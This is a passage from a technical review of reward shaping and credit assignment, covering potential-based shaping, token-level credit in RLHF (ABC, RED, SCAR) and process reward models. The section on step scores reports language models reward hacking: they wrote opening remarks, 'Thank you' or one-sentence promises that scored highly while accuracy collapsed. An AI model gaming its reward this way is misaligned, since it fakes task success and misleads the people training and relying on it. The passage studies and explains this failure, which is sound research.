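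Agents trained with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher final return. Their final returns also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. The methods differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based agents performed about equally well across the whole range. When direct rewards were weighted heavily, agents concentrated on the shaping reward and ran worse, especially when the reward was for staying upright, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways.

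Body height shows the same effect. With direct shaping, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designer had guessed. When the same reward was used as a potential, the robot ran at 0.639 metres and earned a higher baseline return.

However, these agents did not use the bonus from the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount factor in the bonus made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept a discount of 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. The discount can cause problems because, as Müller and Kudenko showed, an agent in a state with potential Φ receives a positive bonus only if the next state's potential is higher by more than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ, which is about 1% of Φ when γ is 0.99. A robot that acts 100 times a second rarely improves its posture that much in one step, so small improvements often receive a negative bonus.

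Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the discount gives up the guarantee. A short calculation shows how much it gives up. Over a long episode, the discounted sum of the undiscounted bonuses is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the later potentials).

The second term is hand shaping at 1% of its nominal strength. The direct version rewarded an upright body with a weight of 5, while the potential version used a weight of 1, for an effective weight of 0.01. Even ten times that is only 0.1, far below 5. This may explain much of the robustness that Jeon and colleagues observed, even though the theorem no longer applied.

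### Turning advice into a potential

It is often easier to say which actions are good than to score every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into potential-based shaping. Their agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses Φ as the potential while it is still learning it. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

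Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice.

The bonus therefore equals the advice. A potential that depends on the action preserves the best policy only if the agent adds it back when choosing actions, as with look-ahead advice in the section on exact redistribution. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this correction uses the initial potential, and that starting Φ at zero therefore makes the correction unnecessary.

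Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that this argument is wrong. The correction has to use the current potential, which stops being zero as soon as learning begins. Without this correction, the agent trains on the true reward plus the advice, which is ordinary hand shaping.

Their counterexample is a 2 by 2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.3. A bad adviser gives a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Going straight to the goal takes two steps and has a discounted return of 0.3. If the advice rewards stepping back from the square next to the goal, going back and forth forever returns 0.3 + 0.3³ + 0.3⁵ + …, or about 0.33. In their experiments, the agent using the 2015 method did not settle on the direct route, and more exploration did not help. The 2015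 tests used only good advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Adding the correct potential back restored the best policy under bad advice, but with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential Φ becomes more negative as the agent follows the advice. When choosing an action, the agent adds the latest value of Φ, which is lower than the earlier values that shaped its rewards, so the correction discourages the actions that the adviser recommended.

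Behboudian and colleagues therefore propose leaving the reward unchanged. Their agent learns its Q-values from the true reward only, and adds a preference for following the advice when it chooses an action. The weight on this preference falls steadily to zero, after which the agent chooses actions using its Q-values alone. Good advice sped up learning in the 2 by 2 grid, a larger grid and a version of Cart Pole, and in the 2 by 2 grid the agent also recovered from bad advice. But the researchers tuned the decay to the quality of the advice. In the 2 by 2 grid, the weight fell to zero over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

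### Exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

Removing the bonus over time is a problem when the agent needs it throughout. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that agents usually need an extra reward for exploring. Random network distillation gives them this reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, which it identifies by how badly a neural network predicts some of their features. Agents can exploit this bonus by seeking out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

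In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of making the bonus safe in this game. They used the game's own score to compare each one with the unmodified bonus.

| Treatment of the exploration bonus | Runs | Score compared with the unmodified bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repays the whole bonus on the last step | 1 for each of two versions | No points at all |
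| Agent repays each bonus one step later | 10 for each of two versions | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031) |
| Bonus falls to zero halfway through training | 20 | Lower, but not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| Action-dependent correction, phased in gradually | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

Cancelling all the shaping bonuses at the end of an episode satisfies the theory but fails numerically, because the final penalty must offset all the discounting since each bonus was given. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step, an episode of 4,500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 must end with a penalty of 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of about this size, and the agents soon learned to stand still. Ordinary potential-based shaping avoids this problem because each bonus is cancelled on the next step. RUDDER's theory avoids it by assuming no discounting,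 but a final correction that preserved discounted totals over that many steps would need the same factor.

The agent with the fading bonus did well at first. As the bonus approached zero, which in theory made the training reward safe, the agent's score fell sharply and never recovered.

The action-dependent method uses two critics, one for the game's reward and one for the exploration bonus. If the first critic rates an action below the policy's average, the method lowers the bonus as needed so that the action also looks worse than average overall. Otherwise, it raises the bonus as needed so that the action does not look worse than average overall. The total bonus can therefore depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping does not allow.

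Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policies, but the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy when a single change of action would be clearly better. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies however inaccurate the potential is. The new method gives up that protection for a more useful bonus, and errors in its critics can let a harmful bonus through. Since the critics are least accurate early in training, the most successful version starts with the unmodified bonus and applies the full correction only at the end.

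### Potentials learned from images

A learned model can also supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model compares pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm and picks the one closer to a goal such as "Open the microwave door." A second, smaller model learns from these comparisons to score single images, and its score becomes the potential. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the object is in its goal position.

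For comparison, a second agent received the learned score directly, as a reward added to the true one. Both agents used the same labelling procedure, so the comparison isolates the effect of the potential-based form fairly well. Each agent had five runs per task. They did about equally well at opening a window and opening a microwave. On the other three tasks (pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch), the direct score interfered with learning a good policy, while the potential sped learning up.

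The judgements were often wrong. They were right 75% of the time for the microwave, 59% for the button and 48% for a drawer, where always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the drawer and on a door with similarly bad labels, the agent with the direct score did worse than one with no shaping, while the agent with the potential did slightly better.

In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. When every label was wrong, the agent learned more slowly at first but still learned to open the door, and eventually did better than the unshaped agent. They suggest that even misleading bonuses can encourage useful exploration. Memory size may also have contributed, because the shaped agents drew on 200,000 past steps and the unshaped ones on a million. This does not affect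 the comparison between the two uses of the learned score, because the agents in that comparison had memories of equal size.

These experiments support the practical value of cancelling bonuses more directly than any of RUDDER's. Errors in the same kind of learned score damaged the final policy when the bonuses didn't cancel, but mostly slowed learning when they did.

### When the potential changes during training

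The potential in these experiments kept changing as new labels arrived. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential still preserves the best policies if each bonus uses the potential in force at the time:

bonus = γ × (new potential of the state the agent enters) − (old potential of the state it leaves).

The shaping reward then adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts the same potential when it leaves. But many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later, when the potential may have changed.

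Suppose an agent moves from a start state with a potential of 0 to a middle state with a potential of 2, then to an end state with a potential of 0. Without discounting, it receives shaping bonuses of +2 and −2, which cancel. Later the middle state's potential rises to 5. If the program updates only the potentials of the states the agent enters, the stored bonuses become +5 and −2, and the route appears to earn an extra 3. If it also updates the potentials of the states the agent leaves, the bonuses become +5 and −5, which cancel again. Müller and Kudenko update both by recalculating all the stored bonuses whenever they retrain the potential.

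*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that changing the potential during training gives the agent a series of slightly different learning problems, each with the same best policies. The agent's value estimates include the old potential, so they must adjust after every change. Müller and Kudenko also note that frequent changes may slow convergence. RUDDER has a similar problem when its credit model changes.

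Potentials that depend on a current subgoal can fail in a less obvious way. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. This score is the potential, and the paper states that it can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policies.

Their formula, however, uses the same subgoal for both potentials in a bonus, even when the agent has just completed that subgoal. Suppose picking up a key completes the first subgoal with a score of 1, and the next subgoal, opening a door, starts at 0.1. The formula adds 1 when the agent enters the state but subtracts only 0.1 when it leaves, so the agent keeps 0.9. If replanning brings the first subgoal back, the agent may be able to collect this amount again. Using the new subgoal's score for the state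 the agent enters would fix the problem.

Their numerical check also does not set the final state's potential to zero. In a three-state task with a best return of 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped return of 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.9² × 1. A final potential of zero would give −0.1. The four potentials they tried did not change the best policy, but others would. The agent in this task can stay at the start forever, for a return of −1. If the final state had a potential of −3, finishing would return 0.9 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.53 before subtracting the starting potential, so the agent would do better never to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 rule out this case, but they can still make the agent prefer the wrong ending in a task that has several.

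Hounwanou and colleagues switched the shaping off in their only training experiment because scoring every step with a language model was too slow on their hardware.

### How the guarantees compare

In the table, the last column gives the objective that training pursues once the condition no longer holds.

| Method | Condition for the guarantee | How implementations commonly break it | What training then optimises |
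|---|---|---|---|
| Hand shaping | No general guarantee | The agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, or the bonus has too much weight | True return plus the bonuses |
| Potential-based shaping | Each bonus is the discounted change in potential, the agent repays the same potential it received, and the final potential is zero | A time limit leaves a potential unpaid, the bonus omits the discount, or the potential or subgoal changes between receipt and repayment | True return plus the potentials that do not cancel |
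| Exact redistribution | Credits add up to the true return, with the same discounting as in training | The method omits the compensation, counts future rewards twice between parts of an episode, or preserves only undiscounted totals | True return plus the errors in the totals |
| Learned replacement reward | The model predicts returns accurately for every policy that training might choose | Training reaches behaviour that is rare or absent in the model's data | The model's predicted return |

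## Experiments that spread a preference model's score over tokens

In the experiments so far, the outcome reward came from a game, a simulator or a task with a known answer. No such reward exists for "write a helpful reply", so developers train a model to supply one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If two scores differ by d, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% for a gap of 1. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model, usually with PPO, to produce answers that score highly, while a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

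The score arrives only after the last token, so redistributing it over earlier tokens could speed up learning. But this outcome reward comes from a learned model, and redistribution that preserves the total reward also preserves the model's errors.

### How Attention Based Credit divides the score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes each token's credit from the attention weights inside the reward model. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network in which each token's representation is an average of information from other tokens, weighted by the attention weights. The model computes its score from the last token's representation, so that token's attention weights indicate which parts of the answer the model drew on.

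Attention Based Credit (ABC) takes the attention weights from the reward model's final layer, averages them across attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer. Each token then receives its weight times the answer's score. If a four-token answer scores 5 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the tokens receive 0.5, 3, 0.5 and 1. The reward model has already computed the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

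In the basic version, the last token also keeps the original score, so the total doubles from 5 to 10. A second version multiplies the token credits by a mixing weight m, between 0 and 1, and the original score by 1 − m, which keeps the total at 5. The total matters when there is a KL penalty, because doubling the score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Chan and colleagues held the total constant in their experiments.

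### Does the proof hold?

Their Proposition 3.1 states that a policy that is optimal for the ABC reward is also optimal for the original score. The proof presents ABC as potential-based shaping, with this potential:

Φ(s) = final score × sum of the attention weights up to the current token.

A potential has to depend on the current state, or at least on the text so far, but the final score and the weights depend on the finished text. Chan and colleagues define the final score as the score of the text the policy would go on to write. This gives each state a potential if the policy is fixed and always picks its most likely token. The proof then uses the same score and weights before and after each token, but this step fails when a token changes how the text will end.

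Suppose the policy is heading for a score of 5, and the tokens so far hold 0.4 of the attention, so the potential is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The policy then picks an unexpected token that leads to a score of 3. In the new finished text, the earlier tokens hold 0.3 of the attention and the new token holds 0.2, so the potential is (0.3 + 0.2) × 3 = 1.5. The potential has fallen by 0.5, but ABC gives the new token a reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

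The potential also violates Grześ's condition that it be zero at the end, because it equals the whole score there. Most non-zero final potentials could change the ranking of answers, but this one only counts the score twice, which leaves the ranking the same.

The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. The weights sum to 1, so each answer's total is its original score times a constant, and the ranking of whole answers stays the same. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, prove the corresponding result for a later method by comparing totals the same way. The argument also covers m = 1, where only the token credits remain, because those credits still add up to the score. Chan and colleagues say that the proposition would not hold in that case. All of this assumes no discounting, which is how they trained.

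### Credit that later tokens can move

An algorithm that evaluates each token by its reward-to-go can go wrong if later actions change the credit for earlier ones, even when the total is preserved, as the A/B example in the section on exact redistribution showed. This can happen in ABC because the ending of an answer affects how much attention its opening receives. The following is derived from the formula, and none of the papers discussed here reports it as an observed failure.

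When the policy chooses an ending, the credit still to come is

reward-to-go = score × (1 − m × attention on the earlier tokens).

Suppose an answer scores 1.0 with ending A, which leaves 70% of the attention on the opening, and 0.8 with ending B, which leaves 25%. Training favours B, the worse ending, whenever m is above 0.4. At m = 1, for example, A has a reward-to-go of 0.3 and B has 0.6. An accurate critic would not help, because it predicts the same future credits and also leaves out the credit already assigned to the opening.

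Training would therefore push the policy towards endings that draw attention away from earlier text when scores are positive, and towards endings that leave it there when scores are negative. But the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, because only the gaps between scores affect its predictions. Subtracting 1 from both scores in the example gives A a reward-to-go of 0 and B a reward-to-go of −0.15, and training favours A again.

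Spreading the score evenly over the tokens has a similar flaw. Say a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer would get the same positive score. After 50 tokens, the policy has half of the credit still to come if it ends at 100 tokens and three quarters if it ends at 200, so the longer answer looks better.

Cao and colleagues' method, SCAR, also fails the causal condition. It credits each phrase or sentence with its Shapley value, the average change in the reward model's score when that piece is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose an opening scores 1 by itself. A neutral ending adds nothing and receives 0. An ending that repeats the opening's content would also score 1 by itself, but adding it to the opening lowers the score to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of 1 (when it is added first) and −0.1 (when it is added second), or 0.45, so a learner that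 looks only at reward-to-go would choose the repetition over the neutral ending.

The size of these effects in practice is unknown. In a sample film review that Cao and colleagues show, ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. If that is typical, ABC moves little credit to earlier tokens and is close to ordinary RLHF.

### What the 2024 experiments found

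Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks, using models very small by current standards. GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests, scored by a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

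| Task | ABC | Ordinary RLHF | Score spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On the reviews, ABC reached ordinary RLHF's best average reward in fewer than half the steps. On the summaries, the intervals overlap. In dialogue, the even split achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain without using any information about the content, so most of the benefit there came simply from having a dense signal. When Chan and colleagues required longer reviews, up to 140–160 tokens, ordinary RLHF often found a good policy and then lost it, while every dense method stayed stable. They say they did not search hard for settings that might have made ordinary RLHF stable.

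They also plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model. ABC earned more reward at almost every level of divergence. They rightly took this as a sign of better optimisation, but the plot cannot show whether the answers improved, because a phrase that the reward model overrates can also raise the score a lot with little divergence.

The better evidence on quality comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic judge whose rankings correlate closely with human ones. It rated the ABC model's answers above the ordinary RLHF model's 69.32% of the time. This evaluation did not use the reward model, so the extra training reward in dialogue did come with better answers. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

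### A better optimum of an imperfect score

Chan and colleagues say that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged but may find better local optima. Both can be true because training may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. They do not expect large gains in final performance, but they say that more stable training might end at a better policy.

The second claim weakens the first claim's reassurance that there is "no danger of objective mismatch". If ABC leads training to a different local optimum, the language model behaves differently, and "better" here means better according to the reward model. The proposition preserves the policy that maximises the reward model's score, which is a learned guess about human preferences.

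*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, uses the term over-optimisation for the danger that the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality eventually gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this in 2023 both when they trained a policy with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes it to the growing difference between the policy's text and the text the reward model learned from. This is the coverage problem from the section on learned estimates, but here the learned quantity is the outcome reward. Retraining the reward model on new answers helps, but in simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the improvement began to level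 off after three rounds.

ABC does not create these errors, since ordinary RLHF trains on the same score. But it could reach them in fewer steps, so a fair test would compare answer quality at equal scores as well as after equal amounts of training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that most studies of over-optimisation use a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people because human evaluation is expensive.

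Chan and colleagues did not run such a test. They acknowledge that better optimisation could worsen overfitting to the reward model. They report that their experiments did not show more over-optimisation than ordinary RLHF, but say they had "not explored this fully".

Xie and colleagues object that ABC and SCAR both depend on an auxiliary reward model that can be exploited. The objection does not rest on a test of either method, and ordinary RLHF depends on the same model. They prefer to replace the learned outcome reward with an automatic check of the answer, which would remove the reward model's errors with or without finer credit. Their objection is therefore a good reason to prefer checkable outcomes where they exist. Open-ended writing lacks such outcomes, and there the objection gives no reason to prefer one score at the end to the same score spread over the tokens.

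### RED and the judgement of GPT-4

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies RUDDER's idea to RLHF. It runs the reward model on the partial answer after each token and credits that token with the change in score. The credits add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone. Since the prompt's score is the same for every answer to it, the ranking of answers does not change.

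RED computes each credit from only the text so far, so it satisfies the causal condition that ABC and SCAR break. The credits already given therefore act only as a baseline. Li and colleagues prove that the advantages are identical with and without RED if the value function is exact. Any gain must then come from a critic that learns more easily or from reaching a different local optimum.

Another experiment tested how much the placement of credit matters by adding random noise to every token's credit and correcting the total at the last token. Training still beat ordinary RLHF when the noise was as large as the normal variation in the credits. This supports the claim that a poor redistribution still permits learning. But random noise averages out, so the test provides little evidence about a model that overrates the same kind of phrase every time.

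Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on question answering and summarisation, using three base models. The reward model and GPT-4 each compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, and the table shows how often each preferred the trained model's. The GPT-4 figures exclude ties and are calculated here from the published counts of wins and losses.

| Task and base model | Reward model: PPO | Reward model: RED | GPT-4: PPO | GPT-4: RED |
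|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 91% | 98% | 52% | 74% |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 69% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 70% | 76% | 56% | 54% |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 77% | 81% | 58% | 67% |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 86% | 88% | 80% | 79% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 81% | 91% | 67% | 74% |

The reward model scored RED above PPO in all six settings. GPT-4 rated RED clearly better in three and one or two points worse in the other three, a difference small enough to be chance. So dense credit did not make the answers worse, but in half of the settings the higher reward-model score came with no improvement in GPT-4's ratings. The two judges disagree most in the first row, on ordinary PPO, whose answers beat the starting model's 91% of the time according to the reward model but only about half the time according to GPT-4. This shows that a policy can drift away from what an independent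 judge prefers even without dense credit.

Human judges favoured RED more clearly. Twenty people each compared answers to ten questions per dataset. On question answering, they chose RED's answers 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. On summarization, they chose RED's summaries 46.5% of the time and PPO's 36.5%.

ABC did badly in the same study. With LLaMA3 on question answering, its average reward was 2.48, compared with 3.97 for PPO and 5.63 for RED, and GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers to ABC's. Li and colleagues suggest this is because attention weights do not capture what the reward model responds to. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the doubts about attention above. With LLaMA on summaries, the reward model scored ABC lower than PPO, but GPT-4 rated it slightly higher.

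In a task with separate models for helpfulness and harm, Li and colleagues added RED to RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. The helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the harm score rose from 0.85 to 2.05, and the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. This was not reward hacking, because the training reward, which was half of helpfulness minus half of harm, fell from about 0.24 to 0.11. In the other four comparisons, all with PPO, RED lowered the harm score and raised the share of safe answers.

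### Successors with separate judges

Cao and colleagues also report a large gain in score on Reddit summaries, where SCAR averaged 4.35 against 1.60 for ordinary RLHF. If the scores are on the scale described at the start of this section, that gap of 2.75 predicts that people would prefer SCAR's summaries about 94% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them 61.2% of the time. In dialogue the gap was only 0.38, which predicts 59%, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers 56.3% of the time. These predictions are rough because they assume every pair has the average gap. Even so, the improvement in summaries seems to have been much smaller by an outside judge's measure than by the reward model's. The judge still preferred SCAR's summaries more often than not, so the result gives no sign that quality had begun to fall.

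In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that token-level credit is too fine, because people judge whole answers and their preferences are noisy. Their method divides the score among sentences, then allows limited differences between the tokens within each sentence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a larger reward model and GPT-4o mini.

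According to the larger reward model, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF by 51.1% to 39.5%, ABC by 48.7% to 43.8%, and SCAR by 45.8% to 44.1%. The narrower margins over ABC and SCAR suggest that those two also beat ordinary RLHF, though the paper does not test this directly. On four further sets of prompts, mostly about toxic or unsafe requests, S2T-RLHF lost to ABC on two and to SCAR on one. Chen and colleagues found that differences in training reward did not necessarily lead to large differences in the judges' preferences. They state that redistribution cannot correct a reward model that gives high scores to undesirable answers.

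They also show one run at a high learning rate in which ABC and SCAR failed. The policy kept moving away from the starting model while its training reward dropped below zero and stayed there for much of the run. With over-optimisation, the training reward would have kept rising as the answers got worse. The run is therefore evidence that fine-grained credit can make training unstable, not that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

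## Experiments that train language models on step scores

Attention Based Credit and RED start from a score for the whole answer and divide it among the tokens. A process reward model scores each step separately, and its scores need not add up to the outcome reward. A policy trained on them can therefore raise its total by changing which steps it writes and how many. Most experiments with these models use the learned scores to replace the outcome reward or add to it.

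### Where the scores come from

A process reward model learns from labelled steps. People can mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. The alternative is to have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and label the step with the fraction of these continuations, called rollouts, that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 rollouts do, the label is 0.75.

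A human label records whether a step is correct, while a label from rollouts estimates the chance of success from that point. But a sentence that only restates an easy problem can score highly on both, because it contains no mistake and the chance of success was already high.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for all the steps, which gives an incentive to write more of them. Ten steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9, while three steps that score 0.95 each add up to only 2.85. If each score were the independent probability that a step is correct, the ten-step answer would be free of errors 35% of the time and the three-step answer 86% of the time. The sum gives more than three times the reward to the answer that is more likely to be wrong. (With scores from rollouts, this is the double counting of Q-values that Jia and colleagues analysed.)

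Other ways of combining the scores rank these two answers correctly but create incentives of their own.

| How the scores combine | Ten steps at 0.9 | Three steps at 0.95 | How a policy can raise the reward without reasoning better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 2.85 | Add steps with positive scores |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.95 | Add easy steps, which dilute the bad ones |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.95 | Write fewer steps, or only harmless ones |
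| Last score only | 0.9 | 0.95 | Imitate the style of successful answers |

### Summed scores and unfinished answers

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of summing in detail in *Stop Summation*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their scorer was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K to classify steps as correct or incorrect. It slightly beat the previous best result on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. When it chose among 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard mathematics test, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote.

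The experiments compared three rewards. The first was the step scores alone. The second was an automatic check of the final answer, worth 1 or 0. The third combined the step scores on all problems with the automatic check on a random 800 of them.

With summed scores, training collapsed at about step 25, with or without the 800 checks. By step 80, the main model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. *Logs of PURE*, the training records the researchers published for their method, PURE, shows that by step 300 the process reward had risen while the share of correct answers had fallen to almost zero. The collapse therefore came from a new flaw rather than one in the outcome reward.

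Cheng and colleagues explain the collapse with an answer the model gave during training to a problem about rotating a complex number. Steps 1 to 3 set out the problem, and steps 4 to 9 are a failed attempt to solve it. The table shows the reward-to-go from each step under the sum and under their alternative, which the next part explains. These values leave out the baseline and the KL penalty.

| Step | Score | Reward-to-go, sum | Reward-to-go, alternative |
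|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The scorer correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But summing the scores makes the three opening steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the two that scored well. An answer that stopped after step 3 would earn 0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99 = 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the full attempt. The trained model learned to write opening remarks and leave the problem unsolved, which is the first of three kinds of reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues describe.

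### Counting only the worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers often judge each answer by its lowest score. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule to training, so the policy maximises the expected value of

min(r₁, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the step scores. If w is the worst step, the return from step t is

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

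Steps before the worst one share the blame for leading to it, and steps after it receive nothing. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

new reward for step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

A low value of T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 produce new rewards that add up to 0.20. The table above uses T = 1, which spreads the weight more widely. Even so, every step in the failed answer becomes less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first mistake.

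With this change, training on step scores alone stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. It was also faster than training on the automatic check, reaching the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Its best saved model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for the check. But at about training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every run that relied on step scores alone.

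By then the policy was answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless remark can get a high score whether or not a solution follows. An answer with no mathematical steps contains no bad ones, so its minimum step score is high. Cheng and colleagues consider this kind of hacking unavoidable with this type of scorer.

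In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found almost the same behaviour with a different scorer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward was the lowest score that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer gave to any step in the model's answer. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to reply to every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

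The minimum rule also breaks the causal condition from the section on exact redistribution, because a later step can change the credit for an earlier one. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.2 and the last step can score either 0.9 or 0.1. If it scores 0.9, the answer's minimum stays at 0.2, but the last step's return is 0 because the worst step has already passed. If it scores 0.1, it becomes the new minimum and its return is 0.1, so an update based on reward-to-go favours the worse step. This problem follows from the formula, but Cheng and colleagues do not report observing it. It arises only when the worst steps have positive scores, and their scorer usually gives wrong steps negative ones.

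### What a few checked answers add

Combining the minimum rule with the automatic check on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the best average accuracy, 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where the combined reward led to 82.5% accuracy and each of the other two rewards led to 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, accuracy averaged about 46% with the combined reward and 45% with each of the others. The combined reward also came first with the other two base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so its advantage is probably real but modest.

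The more important effect was on stability. Cheng and colleagues chose the 800 problems at random, so the policy could not learn to behave well only on the ones with a check. But averaged over all the problems, giving up a correct answer lowers the reward by only 0.1. A trick that raised the process reward by more than that would still increase the total reward, so training might still become unstable if it ran much longer.

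*Logs of PURE* also qualifies the claim that summing was the main cause of the early collapse. When all 8,000 problems had an automatic check, training with summed scores was stable too, and the model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% under the minimum rule. Summing was disastrous when checks were few or absent but made no clear difference when every problem had one. More checks did not always help, since the minimum rule did better with 800 than with 8,000.

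Another run collapsed for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and trained the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with the combined reward. Up to step 360, every long, highly repetitive answer was wrong. At step 361 the automatic check began to accept some such answers, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving repetitive answers a reward of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

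This flaw was in the outcome reward, which depended only on the final answer and not on the repetition around it. Exact redistribution of that reward would have preserved the flaw. The step scores did not prevent the collapse, because the scorer's training data contained no such repetition. Cheng and colleagues do not establish whether doubling the step scores brought on the problem sooner.

### Formulas that change the number of steps

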